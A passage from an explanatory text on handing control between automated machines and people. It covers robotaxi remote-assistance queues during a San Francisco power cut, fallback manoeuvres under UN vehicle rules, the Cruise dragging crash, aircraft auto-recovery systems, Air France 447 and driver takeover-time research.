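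### Why the cars were left waiting

Before Waymo published its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the advice they received, or the company's system for sorting and assigning requests might have failed under the load. Waymo's account of a backlog supports the third, though it doesn't rule out the others for particular cars.

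Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar view in Fortune (2025). He thought the cars' software had probably not failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars stopped and asked for help when unsure, as their designers intended. That design assumed someone would soon be free to answer.

A simple queue shows how quickly this assumption can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 staff each clear one request a minute. They can keep up with 50 requests a minute. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 30 requests a minute and reaches 900 after half an hour. If staff answer in order of arrival, a car that joins the queue then will wait about 13 minutes. Even if the rate immediately falls back to 50 a minute, the staff will need another 45 minutes to clear the backlog.

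The calculation assumes a fixed rate of new requests. A waiting car may not send new requests, which would slow the growth of the queue, but it may also block other cars, which then need help. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening, and pointed out that staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request goes to a different assistant as a separate problem.

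### Why averages mislead

On an ordinary day, cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry or a confusing set of cones. If 3,000 cars each ask about once an hour, the staff get 50 requests a minute on average, and the number exceeds 70 by chance in fewer than 1 minute in 200. A company would reasonably conclude from such records that 70 people were enough.

A power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help at the same time for the same reason. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area and each requests help every 12 or 13 minutes instead of once an hour. They produce about 64 requests a minute, and the other 2,200 cars still produce about 37. The total is roughly 100 requests a minute, although nearly three-quarters of the fleet is outside the affected area.

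Ten hours at 100 requests a minute would barely change the yearly average, raising it from 50 to about 50.1. Planning for the busiest normal hour would not help much either, because the cause of the surge isn't present in any normal hour.

According to its letter, Waymo bases staffing on request rates by city and time of day, and on forecasts of trips and mileage. It expects its cars to need help less often per mile as the software improves, and plans to adjust its staffing accordingly. This makes sense for ordinary days but could leave the company worse prepared for unusual ones. If ordinary requests halved and Waymo halved its staff, a power cut that still produced 100 requests a minute would leave 1,950 waiting after half an hour.

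Waymo can move work from one centre to another if one fails. This protects it against a fire alarm or a network fault in one building, but not against a surge of requests, which makes all the centres busy at once. The distance to the Philippines was probably a minor issue that evening, because the extra tenth of a second a signal takes to travel is tiny compared with minutes in a queue. A San Francisco supervisor nonetheless pressed the company about the distance at a hearing in March 2026.

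### Ways to shorten the queue

The company can add staff, reduce the number of requests, take cars off the road or answer the most urgent requests first. The table below applies each remedy to the invented queue.

| Remedy | Requests a minute | Requests cleared a minute | Waiting after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 900 |
| 20 more staff from the start | 100 | 90 | 300 |
| 20 more staff after 20 minutes | 100 | 70, then 90 | 700 |
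| A message to the fleet that halves requests from the affected area | 68 | 70 | Almost none |
| A quarter of the cars in the affected area park | 84 | 70 | 420 |
| Urgent requests first | 100 | 70 | 900, but few of them urgent |

Extra staff help only if they can start quickly. If a company calls people in from home, a long queue will form before they log on, and the company has to pay for a reserve that is idle on most days.

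Reducing the requests works better here because the cars are all sending nearly the same one. An engineer can decide once how the fleet should treat dark signals, which can replace hundreds of separate answers. Waymo did something like this after the power cut, when it began sending its cars information about regional outages. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, says that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

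The confirmation was there to catch mistakes, so removing it can let some through. If an assistant would have stopped a wrong move at 1 dark signal in 1,000, removing the check would allow seven wrong moves over 7,000 crossings. Whether keeping the roads clear justifies those moves depends on how dangerous they are. Outsiders can't judge this because Waymo declined to tell Markey how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does. Any error in a single instruction to the whole fleet also reaches every car at once.

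Parking some of the cars reduces the load, but a car has to find somewhere to park and may need help to get there. Parking works best before the queue forms. Under a policy described in its letter to Markey, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, brings in more staff or moves sessions to another centre. Waymo suspended its service about three and a half hours after the fire department sent its first crew to the substation. According to city records, most reports of trouble with its cars came after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m., so stopping new rides did not clear the roads quickly.

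Sorting requests by urgency doesn't shorten the queue, but it lets staff answer the most urgent ones first. If 5 of the 100 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an ambulance, staff can answer those at once and still clear 65 others. The software has to identify those cars, which is difficult if the ambulance crew is on hold on a different line. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the March hearing, Waymo has since created a triage system and given its hotline staff more training.

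KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted their messages about areas to avoid to feed directly into Waymo's software, so that some cars could avoid trouble before they had to ask for help. Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the hearing. CPUC (2026) notes that in May 2026 the company gave its state regulator further information on how it protects riders when its operations break down.

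Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. California's rule that a person must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds addresses part of the problem, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request. SFMTA wants the state to also require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and account for how its cars performed in earlier emergencies.

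Companies could also let the cars take the queue into account. Each car's transfer strategy depends on an estimate of how soon someone will answer, and an estimate based on normal days is badly wrong in a surge. If the plant robot at the fork expected to wait 13 minutes at 0.2 points a second, asking would lose it about 150 points to gain 6. A server could send every car the current waiting time, so that cars able to proceed safely alone would stop asking and leave the staff free to help the others.

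This would still require a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A car that loses its signal can't join the queue or learn how long it is, so the last step of its strategy has to be something it can do on its own.

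## Keeping the robot safe until someone else has control

Even when somebody answers a takeover request, they need time to get ready to steer. Until then, the robot has to keep itself and everyone near it out of danger. A car may have to do this for about ten seconds, but the plant robot may have to do it for several minutes if the firefighter is busy with a casualty when the radio link fails.

### Guarded motion and reflexes

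In guarded motion, a person drives while software on the robot blocks dangerous moves, such as driving into a wall or over an edge. The software has to brake while there is still room to stop, which means when the distance to the hazard falls to

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *m*

where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin. Suppose that the plant robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, its software reacts in 0.2 seconds and the margin is 0.3 metres. At 0.5 metres a second, the software has to brake 0.65 metres from the hole. An operator who sees the picture three seconds late and takes another second to react would have to brake 2.55 metres away, perhaps before the hole is visible on the screen.

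Engineers have known how to build guarded motion since the 1960s, but many expensive robots lacked it in 2009, probably because the extra sensors add to the price. Guarded motion can also block a safe move, for example when a laser sensor registers a cloud of steam as a wall, so the plant's authority table includes an override.

Guarded motion only limits what a driver can do, whereas a reflex moves the robot without any command. For instance, the plant robot can back away at once if the floor tilts under it. Reflexes should be few and simple, because a robot that jumps backwards may hit the person behind it.

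Slowing down is often the easiest protection. Slowing to 0.1 metres a second gives the plant robot 60 seconds before it reaches the hole instead of 12, and cuts its braking distance from 25 centimetres to 1. But slowing down can create a new hazard. A slow car on a motorway may get hit from behind, and an aeroplane that flies too slowly stalls.

### When a drone loses its link

A drone in the air can't simply stop and wait, so its operators program a lost-link routine before take-off. A typical small drone waits briefly in case the signal returns, climbs to a set height to clear trees and buildings, flies back to its starting point and lands. But climbing is dangerous under a bridge, and a drone that has also lost satellite positioning can't find its way home and may need to land where it is.

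A large drone's lost-link routine also has to be predictable, because air traffic controllers must keep other aircraft out of the way. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link after taking off in Maryland and flew about 23 miles, entering restricted airspace near Washington. It didn't follow its lost-link routine because a fault affected the software that should have carried it out. The operators restored the link and brought the helicopter back.

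A ground robot that loses its link can often restore it by retracing its path, because it had a signal a few metres back. Most drones don't need this option.

### From takeover request to standstill in a car

Automated lane keeping is one of the few cases in which regulators have set out the whole sequence for transferring control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The driver may do something else but must remain available to take over.

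| Time after the takeover request | What the car must or may do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, turns off films and other entertainment on its displays, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, with its hazard lights on |
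| Normally 13 seconds at the earliest | May start changing lanes to reach a safer place to stop |
| Standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until someone moves it manually |

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, and the driver can still take over while it is stopping. This minimum does not establish that ten seconds is long enough for someone who has been watching a film.

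During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. A car that stays at 130 kilometres an hour for the full ten seconds covers 361 metres. Braking at that limit takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request. At 60 kilometres an hour, it stops after about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

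These distances matter for events known in advance, such as the end of a motorway. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At top speed, it must come more than half a kilometre before the event.

When something unexpected happens, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, but it can't rely on the driver to do so. If a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, it needs to brake at about 3.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. At 100 metres it needs 6.5, which counts as an emergency manoeuvre, and the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve without waiting for the driver.

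The car may skip the wait after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, and the regulation allows for the car no longer meeting all its requirements. This is reasonable, because no rule can make a car with failed brakes stop normally, but it leaves the driver with the least protection in some of the cases where they need it most.

The car must choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, and that choice depends partly on its abilities. Manufacturers may allow speeds above 60 kilometres an hour only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, since a stationary car in a fast lane is a serious hazard. The timings come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those that the responsible UN forum might amend in June 2026.

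### What the new global rules require

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully self-driving vehicles on June 24, 2026. The rules take two legal forms, neither of which automatically became law everywhere that day.

UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries of the draft on July 30, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. There is also a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each country should begin that process, but a country that finds it can't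 adopt the regulation may explain why in writing.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish between driving features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, and features that don't. If the fallback user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" replaces the older term "minimal" and is more accurate, because a car that stops in its lane has reduced the danger but may not have minimized it.

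The new rules leave much more open than Regulation 157 does. According to a summary of draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be at a standstill with its parking brake on. Examples include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

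This freedom makes sense for vehicles as different as a lorry and a small shuttle. Manufacturers have to justify their choices in a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the rules depend more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests. But monitoring works only if companies report the right events. *ADS* (2026), an April paper from the engineers' association SAE, pointed out that under the draft rules companies would not have to report a vehicle that reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or that came into conflict with others on the way there. The forum amended some fallback requirements before the vote.

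Governments are already discussing changes in papers from October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). One British paper covers unresolved questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition and what a vehicle must do after reaching one. Another suggests considering requirements for when a vehicle expects remote help and doesn't get it, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want a vehicle to go straight to its fallback when the person has too little time to take over.

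### When pulling over does harm

On October 2, 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its cars, explaining in its recall report that the software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still. The software had classified this crash as a side impact. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout, but that the software didn't keep track of them. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something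 had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over keeps the road clear, and after a minor scrape the side of the road is usually the best place to be. The car treated an unclear collision as a minor one, so it pulled over, which was safe only if nobody was underneath. A rule to always stay still after a crash would have protected the woman under the car, but it could also leave a car stopped on a railway crossing.

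A stopped robot can also do harm without touching anyone, for example by blocking an escape route. US workplace safety rules forbid placing equipment in an exit route, even temporarily, and require the way to an exit to be at least 28 inches (71 centimetres) wide. Suppose the passage in the plant is 140 centimetres wide and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. Stopping in the middle would leave 40 centimetres on each side, too little for the firefighter and her casualty, while stopping against a wall would leave 80 centimetres on the other side.

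### Ranking fallback states by situation

The team can work out beforehand which fallback state suits which situation:

1. List every state that the robot could reach by itself, such as stopping at once, stopping against a wall or backing into a side bay.
2. For each situation, cross out the states that the robot can't reach with the parts that still work.
3. Estimate the harm from getting to each remaining state, and the harm that builds up for each minute the robot stays there.
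4. Multiply the second figure by the likely wait for someone to take control, add the first and choose the state with the lowest total.
5. Check what happens if the robot has misjudged the situation, and give up the best choice if a mistake would be disastrous.

The second step can hide poor design. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between the attainable condition, which accounts for the driving system's limits, and the expected condition, which doesn't. A car that stops in a fast lane because its software can't change lanes has reached the attainable condition, but if the shoulder beside it was empty, people could reasonably have expected it to pull over. Judging the car only by what was attainable would excuse the designers for the system's weakness. The team should therefore list both the attainable and the expected conditions, and treat any difference between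 them as work to do.

Suppose people need the passage and each option has an invented harm score. Stopping at once does no harm initially, then 2 points of harm a minute. Moving to the wall carries a risk worth 1 point, then does 0.5 points of harm a minute. Backing 15 metres into a side bay carries a risk worth 4 points and does no harm after that. Stopping at once is best if someone will take control within 40 seconds, the wall is best for waits between 40 seconds and 6 minutes, and the bay is best for longer waits. If the passage is empty and stopping in the middle does only 0.1 points of harm a minute, the robot should stay where it is for waits of up to 10 minutes.

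Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone is under the robot, in which case moving would do 200 points of harm. This adds 10 points of expected harm to both options that involve moving. Stopping at once is now best for waits of up to 7 minutes, and someone should have looked underneath by then.

| Situation in the plant | First choice | If that is impossible | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
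| Link down, passage empty | Stop at once | Brake as hard as the robot still can | Driving on without a picture of the floor |
| Link down, people need the passage | Stop against the wall | Stop where the passage is widest | Stopping in a doorway |
| Robot may be touching someone | Lock the tracks and arm, and sound an alarm | Cut the motors if this won't drop the arm | Any movement, including pulling over |
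| Floor giving way | Back up along the same path | Stop and spread the weight with the arm | Turning on the spot |
| Arm holding a valve shut | Keep holding, with the tracks locked | Warn everyone before letting go | Cutting power to the arm |
| Sensors disagree | Stop at once | Brake as hard as the robot still can | Driving to the side bay |

Several situations can occur together, so the team needs to rank them by priority. Possible contact with a person should usually come first. If the floor is also giving way, neither choice is safe, and somebody has to weigh the two risks before the robot goes in. Under the plant's current authority table, the robot may only slow down and stop after the link fails, so the team would have to add permission to back up or move to the wall.

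National rules can contain a ranking too. In the version of China's new standard that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a car whose fallback user hasn't taken over should aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic, or at least stop within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. That order is sensible for a breakdown, but the Cruise crash shows why the car must first check for people underneath it.

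### When the machine takes over from the pilot

Sometimes the person can't act, and the machine has to take control without the person's approval. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns because the forces drain blood from the brain. Since 2014, many US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force developed together.

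The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear, the system gives control back to the pilot, who can also override it during the manoeuvre.

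In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at more than 8 g, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By July 2019 Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven F-16s, and later counts are higher. These counts depend on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, though there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

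Garmin's Autoland, for small civil aircraft, takes over for much longer. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It picks an airport, radios air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands the aircraft, and stops it on the runway.

Its first use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers landed near Denver. Air traffic controllers heard an automated message about pilot incapacitation, but according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were conscious. The cabin had lost pressure, the pilots had put on oxygen masks, and the system had started automatically. They left it on because they were flying among mountains in icy cloud and didn't know what else might be wrong.

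The landing was safe, but the transfer was not entirely smooth by the definition used so far, because the controllers were wrong about who could still fly. It would have been more accurate to tell them that the system had control and the pilots' condition was unknown, and they would still have cleared the runway.

### Avoiding needless interventions

The F-16 system's designers set three priorities in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because pilots will turn off a system they find a nuisance.

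The trigger rule helps to keep needless interventions rare. In a simplified calculation, the height an aircraft needs to recover is

*h* = *v* sin γ × *t* + (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos γ) + *b*

Here *v* is the aircraft's speed, γ the angle of the dive, *t* the time it takes to roll upright, *a* the acceleration available for curving upwards and *b* a safety buffer. Suppose the aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, rolls upright in one second and keeps a 50-metre buffer. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to curve its path upwards. It then needs about 290 metres of height in a 30-degree dive, but only about 70 in a 5-degree dive. The predictive rule would not trigger during a normal low-level flight at 100 metres, whereas an alarm fixed at 290 metres would go off throughout.

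Uber's test car also waited to avoid false alarms, but it waited one second whether or not there was still room to stop. The F-16 system waits only while its own recovery would still work. This depends on accurate predictions, but the terrain map won't show a new radio mast, and damage to a wing could make the real recovery slower than predicted.

The harm from an unnecessary intervention also affects how early the system should step in. An unexpected 5 g pull can injure someone or ruin an attack run, so it should come at the last moment. An unneeded automatic landing mostly disrupts other air traffic, and pilots short of oxygen often don't notice that their judgement is failing, so it makes sense for Autoland to start early and let a pilot who is well cancel it.

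In the plant, the robot should intervene late when the firefighter is steering. With the same braking figures as before and her speed limit of 0.3 metres a second, the software can wait until the robot is 45 centimetres from the hole. The robot should then brake without turning, show her the edge on the panel and let her drive again as soon as she steers away.

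## Preparing a person to take over

While the robot keeps itself safe, the person who has answered its request has to get ready. Someone who was busy with something else has to regain four things:

- a working posture, with hands on the controls and eyes on the road or screen
- attention to the parts of the scene that matter
- situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next
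- a feel for the controls, such as how far the robot turns for a given push on the joystick

A person may regain physical control before they understand the situation. An operator can grab a joystick in about two seconds but may need much longer to work out that one of the robot's tracks is slipping. People also differ in what they lack at the start. In the plant, the firefighter can already see the floor but has never touched the controls, whereas the operator knows how to use the controls but sees the floor only on a screen.

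### Why automation leaves people unprepared

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are often least prepared to take over from a machine when they are most needed. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, which are mostly the hard ones. The paper is mainly about process industries, with some examples from aircraft.

Physical skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched the automation for years may be a beginner again. If the process starts to swing after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or they have misjudged their own action. Something has usually gone wrong before a takeover, so they need more skill than usual.

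Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

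Asking people to watch the automation closely doesn't solve this. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Her paper argues from earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and its argument applies more to some machines than to others. She recommends automatic shutdown when shutting down is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response when a failure develops within seconds. The problem is hardest for a machine that can't just stop, such as an aircraft in the air.

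### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At about 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also dropped the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

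France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report. One co-pilot took the controls almost immediately and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The other co-pilot briefly took control, and the first took it back without saying so. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

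The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the stall warning then misled the crew. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning came back.

Someone took the controls very quickly, but the co-pilots lacked an understanding of the situation and a feel for the aircraft at that height. The BEA found that neither had been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there, and that surprise played a large part in the first mistakes. This fits Bainbridge's argument closely. But other crews had kept control after similar faults, so the sudden transfer did not make the crash inevitable.

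### From first touch to stable control

Researchers have measured these stages of recovery in drivers, at first mostly in simulators. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees ride in a simulated self-driving car at 120 kilometres an hour while doing a search task on a screen. The car ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a crash in their lane. At that moment a takeover request sounded, 5 or 7 seconds before they would hit the wreck. A comparison group drove the same route manually and got no warning.

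| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Strongest acceleration, drivers taking over | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The drivers with two extra seconds used about one of them to decide and the other to carry out the manoeuvre. Even so, they handled the car much more roughly than people who had been driving all along. Only a few in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot. The researchers analysed only 28 of the drivers who took over, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times could easily be due to chance.

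Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off, which happened either every six minutes or whenever the driver looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds, then exaggerated ones for another 10 to 15. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles an hour travels more than a kilometre.

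The car wandered least in the first 10 seconds, when the driver was doing the least, so the takeover would have looked successful if the test had ended there. The drivers faced no sudden hazard during the minute, so the experiment shows how long steering takes to settle but not how likely a driver is to crash in the meantime. Merat and colleagues' participant counts also don't quite add up (46 people, 12 with missing data, 37 in the results).

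Schwarz, Brown and colleagues found a similar gap in a smaller study of 20 drivers, *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*. On average, drivers took control 4.1 seconds after a request, but their gaze often took more than 20 seconds to return to normal, and their steering took up to 30. For 15 to 25 seconds, a driver may therefore control the car without being ready for a new hazard. Morgan, Alford and colleagues call the return to the controls "takeover" and the return to normal driving "handover". Designers need to know which of these stages a reported time, such as four seconds, refers to.

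### Why an average is not enough

Most takeovers aren't emergencies. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or watch the system until the car prompted them to take over, with no hazard ahead. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. Takeovers were slower and varied more when drivers were reading. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than in urgent tests.

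A driver who takes 25 seconds may see no reason to hurry. But a car under UN Regulation 157 may begin to stop after ten seconds, before that driver responds. Neville Stanton, in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), urged designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median. A time budget set at the median would be too short for half of all drivers.

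In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time, and Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise the results in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* People responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device, and when the request combined a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Age made no consistent difference. Faster responses were not always better, however. Drivers in Gold's study reacted faster with less warning, but three of those given 5 seconds' warning stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily.

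The classic experiments are about a decade old, and newer work on real roads partly revises their findings. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite studies in which drivers responded faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still over repeated rides. But a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers' attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving. Practice seems to shorten the time drivers take to first touch the controls more than the rest of the recovery. A 2025 road study by Kim and colleagues also found that drivers could be confused about which mode the car was in after a transfer.

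Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran a test with eight Dutch driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams but was driven by a hidden professional. The assessors described their thoughts aloud as they received 54 ordinary and 34 urgent takeover requests. They checked their mirrors straight away and wanted to know the reason for the request. When they could see no reason, some wondered what they had missed. They also took over 43 times without a request, often because the car was holding up other traffic.

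The study's participants were experts who never fully stopped watching the road, and they took over by pressing two buttons rather than by steering. The study is therefore better evidence of what a well-prepared driver looks for than of how long an ordinary driver needs to take over. A language model identified the main themes in the transcripts, although other models produced similar ones.

### When the warning comes too late

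A person can't prepare to take over if the system gives up control just before a crash. In 2022 NHTSA reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. In the cases with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds. In 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

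Drivers in Gold's study needed about two seconds to start braking, even with a clear signal, so a transfer in the last second leaves the driver almost no time to act. Tesla tells drivers to watch the road while Autopilot is on, so in principle they are already paying attention when they need to take over. This is a weak safeguard for the reason Bainbridge gave about monitoring.

NHTSA had selected these crashes for investigation, so its figure does not show how often Autopilot disengages late in general. It also does not confirm some critics' suspicion that Tesla designed the system to shift blame onto drivers, because software that recognises an obstacle late will also disengage late.

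Sometimes a person has to take over without warning. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently. Each driver made two drives, one in which they only had to read roadside signs and one in which they also had a task on a screen near the gear lever. The screen task made drivers slower to take over and more likely to leave their lane. Their eyes moved erratically after the failure, probably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

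### A time budget for the plant robot

Suppose the plant robot's sensors first pick up the edge of the hole from six metres away. In this invented example, the software takes 1 second to detect the problem, the request takes 0.5 seconds to cross the radio link, and the operator needs 12 seconds to understand the situation. The table compares a robot that keeps moving at 0.5 metres a second with one that slows to 0.1 metres a second as soon as it has detected the hole.

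| Stage | Time | Distance at full speed | Distance if the robot slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects the hole | 1 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Request crosses the link | 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 0.19 m |
| Operator understands | 12 s | 6 m | 1.22 m |
| Total | 13.5 s | 6.75 m | 1.91 m |

At full speed, the robot would fall into the hole before the operator was ready. Guarded motion would prevent this by braking 0.65 metres from the edge, but the operator would then take over a robot with little room to turn. If the robot slows down instead, about four metres remain when the operator is ready. The operator's first command also takes half a second to reach the robot, which travels another 25 centimetres in that time at full speed, or 5 centimetres at the lower speed.

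The operator needs twelve seconds to understand the situation, but learning to steer well may take longer. If the operator needs another 20 seconds to get used to steering the tracks, the robot would cover 10 metres in that time at full speed but only 2 metres at the lower speed. The software should therefore keep the speed limit in place after the operator takes control and raise it gradually.

A slow operator must also have enough time to take over. Someone who needs 30 seconds to understand the situation would take control after the slowed robot had travelled about 3.7 metres, with 2.3 metres left. If the team had tested only people who needed 12 seconds, they might have chosen a speed too high for this person to take over in time.

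### What a takeover request should contain

A good request includes what is wrong, what the robot is doing, how much time is left and what the robot needs. The assessors' search for a reason shows why it matters to include what is wrong. A driver who doesn't know this can't tell whether to look for a hazard or simply resume driving.

Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher and pilot, also argues in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that automated systems used by air traffic controllers and pilots should clearly indicate their current state, any change they are about to make, and anything that will prevent an expected change. The person taking over can then anticipate a problem instead of discovering it from the machine's behaviour.

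In the plant, the wording depends on who receives the request:

| Content | Operator's screen, link working | Firefighter's panel, link down |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | "Hole ahead, not on the map" | "Operator can't reach this robot" |
| What the robot is doing | "Slowing down" | "Stopped, and will stay still" |
| How long is left | "Will stop by itself in 50 seconds" | "No time limit" |
| What it needs | "Choose a way round, or take the joystick" | "Press here to move it out of your way" |

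The firefighter's version leaves out the map because she can see the passage, and she can see the hole if she looks four metres further along. It should still tell her about anything she can't see, such as a weak floor the robot has already measured.

A clearly worded question can still get a wrong answer. In one case, a Waymo car passed a school bus's stop sign after a remote assistant misinformed it. Hand position and a feel for the controls were irrelevant because the assistant didn't have to steer, only to make an accurate judgement about the bus without being there.

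Such a request could include the last few seconds of video, because a passing vehicle may hide the stop sign in a single picture. The software could also compare the assistant's answer with what the car's sensors detected and, if the two conflict, ask a second person. This would take a few more seconds, but a car behind a school bus can usually wait that long.

### Requests in stages

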